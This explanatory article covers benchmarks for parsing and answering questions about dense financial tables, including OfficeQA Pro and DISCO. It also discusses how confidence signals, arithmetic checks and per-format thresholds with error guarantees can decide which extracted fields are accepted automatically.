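Scores on the benchmark have risen since March 2026. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported 50% for GPT-5.5 in May. Nik Bozhinov's *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA* later reported 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.65% for the system from Parsewise, Bozhinov's own company. Those two scores differ by one question. Changing only the parser changed GPT-5.4's score by 20 points, so scores from different companies are hard to compare unless the companies used the same files and tools.

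Bozhinov also argues that 15 of the 133 official answers are worse than the ones Parsewise's system found, and gives the system a revised score of 69.9%. If all 15 of those official answers are wrong, a perfect system could score at most 88.7% by the official key.

Databricks has since released a second version with different documents. *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes them as federal accounting records from 1793 to 2024, again with dense tables and figures that changed over time. Standard agents averaged 26% on this version, according to a post on the Databricks Community site. With the same models, Databricks' own agent product, Genie, scored an average of 24 points higher and reached 60% at best, so the software around the models nearly doubled the average score.

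### How DISCO finds the step that failed

OfficeQA Pro compares whole systems with different inputs. Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *DISCO*, looked for the cause of individual errors by scoring parsing separately from answering. They sent the same questions through three routes:

- OCR software writes out the page, and a language model answers from that transcript.
- A vision-language model writes out the page, and a model then answers from the transcript.
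- A vision-language model answers directly from the image.

For the first two routes, they checked whether the correct answer appeared in the transcript and whether it appeared in the final response. Together, the two checks suggest where to look for the cause:

| Answer in the transcript | Answer in the response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both steps worked |
| Yes | No | The answering step failed |
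| No | No | The parser lost or changed the answer |
| No | Yes | The model guessed or inferred it, or the check missed a match |

GPT-5 nano is the clearest example. It answered 87.7% of 500 questions about scanned forms and letters correctly from the image, but 42.5% from its own transcript. The transcript contained the answer to only 44.8% of the questions, so the model made good use of the text it had, and nearly all of the loss came from transcription. It must have been able to read most of the missing text, since it could answer from the same images, and it probably left that text out when asked to transcribe the whole page.

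The check also showed that one parser had become worse. Transcripts from one version of Mistral's OCR system contained 84.8% of the answers, but those from a newer version contained only 61.5%. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 55.5% when it worked from the newer transcripts. Companies should therefore rerun their test slices after every parser update, even if they haven't changed the model.

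The last row of the table shows the method's weak point. On a set of longer documents, Benkirane and colleagues found 125 responses that contained the correct answer although the transcript did not. About half were failures of the check, which treated "$10,000" and "$ 10,000" as different. They attribute another 39% to visual reasoning, such as counting bullet points, but they also say that the model on this route received only the transcript, not the image. A better explanation may be that some responses were long enough to contain a short answer such as "3" by chance. With one prompt, responses averaged 366 characters.

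No single route was best for every kind of document. The scores show how often the response contained the correct answer:

| Documents | OCR, then answer | Model's transcript, then answer | Directly from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned forms and letters | 84.1% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| Infographics | 73.5% | 63.7% | 77.8% |
| Documents of several pages | 51.7% | 48.8% | 49.8% |

Answering directly from the image worked best on single pages, where much of the meaning depends on layout. On longer documents, OCR led by two points on about 400 questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

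In pure transcription, OCR systems got 9.9% of handwritten characters wrong on average, compared with 15.1% for vision-language models. But GPT-5 mini, given a prompt written for handwriting, did slightly better than the best OCR system. Vision-language models were clearly better on photographed text in several languages, and neither type was clearly better on French medical prescriptions.

DISCO tested models that were small or already old by 2026, and it has no separate test for tables. Its single-page results also differ from those of OfficeQA Pro, where all three models did better with parsed text than with images. A likely reason is that a form has a few dozen values in large print, while a Treasury table can have hundreds in small print. A company that processes both forms and dense tables has reason to test parsed text and images on each.

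### Querying the table instead of reading it

A system can also avoid having the model read the table at all. Software loads the parsed table into a database or a *dataframe*, a table that a program can work with, and the model writes a query. For the defence question, the first step might look like this:

```
SELECT SUM(defence_spending)
FROM monthly_spending
WHERE year = 1940
```

The model needs to see only the column names. The database finds the values by name, whatever the column's position, and adds them without arithmetic errors. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues saw human annotators type 0.8525 for 0.88525, but never saw agents make this kind of mistake when working through programs. When agents occasionally did sums without code, they made errors that a program would have avoided.

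However, access to code did not raise scores overall in OfficeQA Pro. Given the right pages as parsed text, the three models averaged 59.6% in a single call without code and almost the same as agents that could run programs. Opus gained 10 points as an agent, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and Gemini lost 10. The agents also differed in their prompts and other tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of queries. Still, the result fits the finding that many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong formula or figure, which running a program does not correct.

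Queries also depend on having one kind of value in each column. Megagon Labs' *Representation Matters More Than You Think in LLM Systems* summarises the experiment behind *Same Content, Different Representations*, which compared ordinary tables with versions that merged several columns into prose. For example, a table might have separate columns for a person's department and salary:

```
name, department, salary
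Bob, Engineering, 95000
```

The merged version might contain this instead:

```
name, details
Bob, "Bob works in Engineering and earns 95,000 a year."
```

A query for everyone in Engineering who earns over 90,000 works on the first version but not on the second, which has no salary column. Megagon Labs reports that the accuracy of SQL-based systems fell by as much as 30 to 45 percent on such tables, although the content was the same. Language models that read the text handled the merged columns much better, but did worse on long tables and on questions with several steps. Hybrid systems, which combined queries with a language model, were less accurate than the best specialised system in some cases but more consistent across the two versions.

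So a company could have a model split such sentences into columns before loading them. This extra parsing step can introduce errors, but the company can check the output once and then query it many times.

If the parser attaches a header to the wrong column, no query can repair the error. For example, if it swaps the two "Total" labels in the 1990 table, a query for the total amount of currency returns $19.6 billion instead of $297.5 billion. Adding the two columns and comparing the result with the printed grand total of $317.1 billion would expose a misread digit, but not the swap, because the sum is the same in either order. To catch the swap, someone has to check the labels against the page, or the system has to run the page through a second parser and compare the outputs.

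Parsing can also lose a table's units. A 1941 bulletin gives customs duties in thousands of dollars, and a 1980 bulletin gives government debt in millions, with the unit printed in a line above the table. If the software loads only the rows and columns, a query that combines tables from different decades can be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Storing the unit, the bulletin's date and the page number beside every value can prevent this.

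## Lowering confidence on formats where a system is weak

A company that knows its system misreads dense tables may have to keep using it until it finds a fix. In the meantime, the system can report a lower probability that each figure from those tables is correct, such as 79% instead of 99%. It can also require higher confidence before accepting these figures automatically, or send them all to a person or to a second method, such as a parser that reads dense tables better.

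Reported probabilities are useful only if they are well *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the system is right. About 79% of the figures marked 79% should be correct. *Selective prediction* accepts outputs above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person or another method.

### Where confidence comes from and how it fails

A confidence signal has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

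Three recent studies tested common signals this way. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, put questions about Wikipedia tables to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o extract fields from invoices. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extract fields from invoices and order forms. These are the AUROC values:

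| Signal | Table questions, Llama 3.3 70B | Invoice fields, GPT-4o | Invoices and order forms, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the output tokens | – | 0.71 | – |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Agreement between four table formats | 0.74 | – | – |

Token probabilities measure how strongly a model favours each piece of text it writes. If the model loses its place in a wide table and copies the amount for week 23 instead of week 24, it may still give every digit a high probability, because the digits are legible. Kumar points out that a model can also give high probabilities to text it copies from garbled OCR output.

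Asking the model for its confidence often works no better. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% on the table questions and answered 76.2% of them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81. But the AUROC was 0.51, about chance, when Voss instead asked the model in a second step whether its answer was correct.

Repeated sampling can reveal errors that vary between attempts, such as the misread 8 in the 1945 Treasury table. But Jin and colleagues note that it misses systematic errors, where the model gives the same wrong value every time. It can also miss a parser's mistake, because the mistake is in the input to every sample.

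The way a system summarises disagreement also matters. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) takes several readings of each cell and calculates

uncertainty = median distance from the median reading / size of the median reading

Suppose five readings of a cell are 410, 410, 410, 385 and 440. Their distances from the median, 410, are 0, 0, 0, 25 and 30. The median of those distances is zero, so the uncertainty is zero even though two readings disagree. The study also summarises a whole table by the median, mean or maximum uncertainty of its cells. Ten doubtful cells in a table of 1,000 would barely change the median, so the maximum is the safer choice.

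Voss varied the input instead of resampling the output, writing each table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV and checking whether the model gave the same answer to all four. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did. This signal should suit wide tables, because a model that loses track of the columns in CSV may still find the right value in JSON. However, all four versions come from the same parsed table, so comparing them can't reveal a parsing error.

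A second check against the original page can expose some parser mistakes. This might be another model that reads the page, or a test like the visual-consistency gate, which compares the page with a picture of the parsed table. Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence when both have the same weakness, such as too few vision tokens for a dense page.

### Checking whether columns add up

Arithmetic checks don't depend on a model's confidence at all. Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, used them to recover historical election tables in which each column ends with a printed total. Their system accepts a column automatically only if

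sum of the cells − printed total = 0

Suppose a column for week 1 lists 410 for bolts, 120 for nuts and a total of 530. If the parser reads 120 as 170, the sum is 580 and the check fails. If it swaps the two amounts, the sum is still 530, and only row totals would reveal the mistake. Neither kind of total would reveal a wrong header, such as the swapped labels in the 1990 Treasury table.

The system accepted 2,042 of 2,201 columns from Wisconsin reference books. It marked another 118 as faithful copies of a page whose printed total was wrong, and withheld the remaining 41. The researchers were able to check 934 of the accepted sums against official returns, and 933 matched.

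The check was much less reliable when the OCR output was poor. On three poorly scanned pages from 1888, standard open-source OCR tools read no columns correctly in their main runs. Across all the settings the researchers tried, 23 columns of output passed the check, and all of them were wrong. A matching total is therefore good evidence only when the parser already reads most columns correctly.

Longer columns are more likely to fail this check, even when their cells are equally reliable. In Wisconsin's general elections, about 1.1 cells per 1,000 had a defect. At that rate, the check would reject 5% of 45-row columns and 54% of 700-row columns. Printed subtotals help because a failed sum then narrows the search to a short block. Zhou and Snyder calculate that the best block length is about 1/√θ, where θ is the share of cells with a defect, or 30 rows here. They also warn against filling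 in an illegible cell with the number that makes the column add up, because the column would then pass the check even if other cells were wrong.

### Adjusting confidence for the size of a table

It is easy to correct a model's average confidence without showing which of its answers are wrong. Voss applied *Platt scaling*, a standard method that fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, and Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.315 to 0.029. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.518, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. If a model's stated confidence is 98% for almost every answer and 69% of its answers are right, changing every 98% to 69% fixes the average but still gives those answers the same confidence, whether they are right or wrong.

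He then added properties of the table and the question to the formula. In outline, it becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c + w₂ log rows + w₃ log columns + …))

where c is the stated confidence and the weights come from examples with known answers. Adding the numbers of rows and columns raised AUROC to 0.588, and adding the complexity of the question and other features raised it to 0.619. The model was less likely to be right on tables with more rows.

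Suppose w₃ is −1, so that each doubling of the columns halves the odds of a correct answer. With the stated confidence unchanged, a probability of 95% at 8 columns becomes 90% at 16, 83% at 32 and 70% at 64. If accuracy instead collapses beyond 25 columns, this smooth curve will give estimates that are too low just below that threshold and too high just above it, so the formula also needs a yes/no term for "more than 25 columns".

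No study appears to have measured whether confidence stays accurate as tables become denser. Voss's work seems to be the closest published test of confidence by format or table size, but it doesn't report how well confidence works at each size. *Uncertainty Quantification in Table Structure Recognition* (Ajayi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the uncertainty of individual cells, partly from how they relate to their neighbours, to reduce human checking.

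### ExtractConf: two readings of one document

Kumar's system, ExtractConf (June 2026), combines many weak signals. GPT-4o reads each document twice, once to give the value of a named field, such as the due date, and once to scan the page and list the values it finds. The first prompt pushes the model to answer even when the field is missing, while the second tends to miss hard-to-see values. A value that appears only in response to the first prompt is therefore suspicious.

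A statistical model then uses 40 features to estimate the probability that the value is correct. These include the agreement between the two readings, the token probabilities, the OCR software's confidence, image sharpness and the distance between the value's locations in the two readings.

Kumar trained this model on 1,072 fields from real invoices and tested it on 267 others, of which about 73% were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.928 with the second reading and 0.911 without it, a difference that could be due to chance on so few fields. Signals from the OCR software alone reached 0.896, which suggests that many errors came from text that was hard to read.

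In the top confidence band, 99.1% of the fields were correct, 25.8 points above the base rate. This band cannot cover the 80% of fields that the paper reports, because only 73% of all fields were correct, which limits accuracy at 80% coverage to about 92%. The 99.1% would fit one error in about 110 fields, which is roughly 40% of the test set. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 95%.

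When Kumar applied the system to shop receipts without retraining, it still ranked fields well (AUROC 0.858), but its probabilities were off by 24 points on average. Adjusting the probabilities with labelled receipts cut the average error to 2.5 points.

Some of these features would be less useful on a dense table. The system checks whether the extracted value appears anywhere in the OCR text, so an amount from the wrong week would pass. Both readings also come from the same model, which could misread the same row both times. The study gives no separate results for tables. Kumar works at Perfios, a company that sells financial software, so he isn't a disinterested judge of the system.

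### A bank's threshold with a guarantee

In September 2026, Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC went a step further and set a limit on the error rate among accepted fields. Their system estimates a probability p that each extracted field is correct, based on three groups of checks:

- whether the text is legible and the OCR software agrees with the model
- whether the value is where this field usually appears on pages with a similar layout
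- whether the value has a valid format, fits the arithmetic on the page and matches the answer of a second model

In one example, Gemini gave 08/06/2020 as the issue date of a broadcast confirmation, with a stated confidence of 99.5%. That was the print date, which appeared at the foot of the page. Issue dates rarely appear there, so the system gave Gemini's answer an 8.3% probability of being correct and chose Qwen's answer, which was correct.

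The system accepts a field if p is at least a threshold λ. The *selective risk* is the error rate among accepted fields:

R(λ) = P(field is wrong | p ≥ λ)

The bank chooses an error budget α, such as 10%, and a small probability δ that the procedure may fail. A method called *Learn-Then-Test* then picks a threshold λ̂ for which

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

In outline, it works as follows:

1. Take a calibration set of fields with known correct answers that played no part in training the confidence model.
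2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted fields and the errors among them.
3. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above α. Keep the threshold only if this is very unlikely, with an allowance for the number of thresholds tried.
4. Of the thresholds that remain, use the one that accepts the most fields.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score will force the system to accept very little. The guarantee requires future documents to come from the same mix as the calibration set. Jin and colleagues don't give the value of δ they used.

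They tested the system on three public datasets and measured the share of fields it could accept at each error budget:

| Documents | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| 200 synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| 200 advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

With the models' stated confidence alone, the system could accept at most 7.0% of fields at a 10% error budget. The improvement is large, but one error in ten is far too many for most payments, and the table doesn't report results for budgets below 5%.

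The study also covers only single-value fields, such as a due date or a total, and leaves out the tables in the synthetic invoices. The layout check may be weaker inside a table, because the amounts for weeks 23 and 24 are side by side and both in plausible places. OCBC has an interest in the result, since it would save money by checking fewer documents by hand.

### VERDICT: when a higher threshold doesn't help

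In *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, October 2026), a small vision-language model marks where on the page each extracted value came from, and a statistical model separately estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the marked location is right. A reviewer can then check the marked spot instead of searching the whole page. The researchers work at Quantiphi, a company that builds AI systems for businesses.

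Their results on new types of document show how a threshold can fail. The table gives the share of accepted locations that were correct, with the share of fields accepted in brackets:

| Minimum confidence | Same kinds of document as in training | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.8% (92%) | 68.4% (77%) | 84.2% (58%) |
| 80% | 94.1% (77%) | 67.8% (63%) | 77.5% (31%) |
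| 90% | 95.9% (67%) | 66.8% (54%) | 74.5% (23%) |

Raising the confidence threshold made the accepted locations more accurate on familiar documents. On the two new document types, it rejected more fields, and the locations it still accepted were slightly less accurate on one type and clearly less accurate on the other. A company that raised the threshold for a format where its system is weak could therefore give its reviewers more work and get a higher error rate among the fields it accepts.

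*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in older systems. On photos labelled by hair colour, raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst group, because the model was more confident in its wrong answers for that group than in its right ones. In a language task, accepting only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst. Because the effect of a threshold can differ this much between groups, it has to be tested on the format where the system is weak.

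Further training on about 120 labelled fields can improve a system's confidence scores on a weak format, but it does not always do so. With 117 fields from the shareholder notices, the AUROC for confidence in locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905. With 124 fields from the registration forms, it rose from 0.675 to 0.829. The AUROC for confidence in values rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the registration forms.

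Harikrishnan and colleagues also found that value confidence worked less well when a document had several fields of the same kind, such as two dates. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 lower for those fields in every setting. A statement with 52 weekly amounts has many more fields of the same kind, though the study didn't test such tables.

### One error budget for all formats

Even a threshold with a valid guarantee can leave a weak slice unprotected. Suppose a company sets a budget of 2% errors among accepted fields. Of those fields, 95% come from ordinary documents and have an error rate of 1%, while 5% come from dense tables and have an error rate of 21%. The overall error rate is

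0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2.0%

The system meets the budget even though about one in five accepted figures from dense tables is wrong. Out of 10,000 accepted fields, the 9,500 ordinary ones contain 95 errors and the 500 from dense tables contain 105, so more than half the errors come from 5% of the fields.

The overall guarantee also fails easily when the mix of documents changes. If a new supplier raises the share of dense tables from 5% to 10%, the error rate rises to 3.0%, even though the system reads each kind of document as well as before.

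In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions, using three small open models. They set one overall threshold for a 10% error budget. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. Even with the mix unchanged, it exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials, more than the 5% they had set the method to allow. They attribute this excess to the small calibration set.

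The remedy is to calibrate each slice separately, so that ordinary documents and dense tables each have to meet the budget. When Salem and colleagues set a separate threshold for each difficulty level, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials. However, the models answered fewer questions. The share answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B.

In the company's case, suppose a stricter threshold for dense tables accepts only 150 of the 500 fields, with an error rate of 2%, or about three errors instead of 105. The other 350 fields go to reviewers, which is 3.5% of the fields the system used to accept automatically. The overall error rate among accepted fields falls to about 1%.

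### The cost in labelled examples

To show that a threshold meets the budget on dense tables, the company needs enough dense tables with known correct answers. If n accepted fields contain no errors, they support an error budget of α when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

The left side is the chance of seeing no errors in n fields if the true error rate were α. With δ at 5%, the minimum numbers of accepted fields are:

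| Error budget | With no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers count only the fields that the threshold accepts. If it accepts 30% of the fields in dense tables, a 2% error budget requires about 500 labelled fields if none of the accepted ones is wrong, or nearly 800 if one is. The labelled fields should also come from many different documents.

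Testing more slices requires more data from each one. To be 95% confident that five slices all meet the budget, a company can apply a simple correction that divides δ by five. Each slice then needs 228 accepted fields without an error instead of 149. Salem and colleagues use this correction and leave out any group with fewer than 30 examples. A company should therefore define a few slices where it has found a real weakness, not one for every possible layout.

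Some methods of calculating the bound are also more cautious than necessary. *LEC* (2025) reports that a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality gave no usable threshold for the small model Qwen2.5-3B on trivia questions, while two other methods gave one.

A company can collect labels during its normal work by having reviewers check every field from dense tables for a while and using their corrections as the labels. In the example above, the company would have 500 labelled fields after processing 10,000, and could then test whether a threshold is safe. If no threshold is safe, or if dense tables are so rare that automation would save little work, the company can keep sending them all to reviewers.

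### Formats with no calibration data

When a format is new, the calibration set has no examples of it, so no threshold comes with a guarantee. Jin and colleagues argue that unfamiliar layouts are not a serious problem for a bank because most of its documents use recurring templates. When a layout is unfamiliar, their layout check has little to compare it with, so they expect the system to send the document to a person. Each reviewed document also joins the collection of known layouts. The guarantee does not cover their expectation about how the score will behave, and the results from VERDICT are a reason to doubt that confidence always falls on unfamiliar documents.

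The document's features are a safer basis than the confidence score for deciding whether to send a page to a reviewer. Software can count the columns and characters on a page and measure how similar its layout is to known layouts. If the calibration set contains tables of up to 25 columns, a table with 40 should go to a reviewer however high its confidence score, because accuracy could drop anywhere between 25 and 40 columns. For scans, the column count comes from a parser and may be wrong, so a page should also go to a reviewer if two parsers give different counts.

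In the method that Salem and colleagues developed, a group with no approved threshold of its own uses the threshold of a broader group. This could bring back the original problem for a rare format such as dense tables, because the broader group may meet its error budget even if most of the errors are in the rare format. It would be safer to reject the field when its group has no approved threshold.

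Once the company starts accepting fields from a new format automatically, it has to keep checking some of them. Otherwise it would get new labels only for the fields the system rejected, and couldn't tell how many of the accepted ones are wrong. Jin and colleagues note that banks already have to check samples of the items they approve automatically.

These samples should also be drawn separately for each slice. If 21% of the accepted fields from dense tables are wrong, checking ten of them at random, each from a different document, will find at least one error about 90% of the time. Ten fields drawn at random from all accepted fields would usually include none from dense tables.
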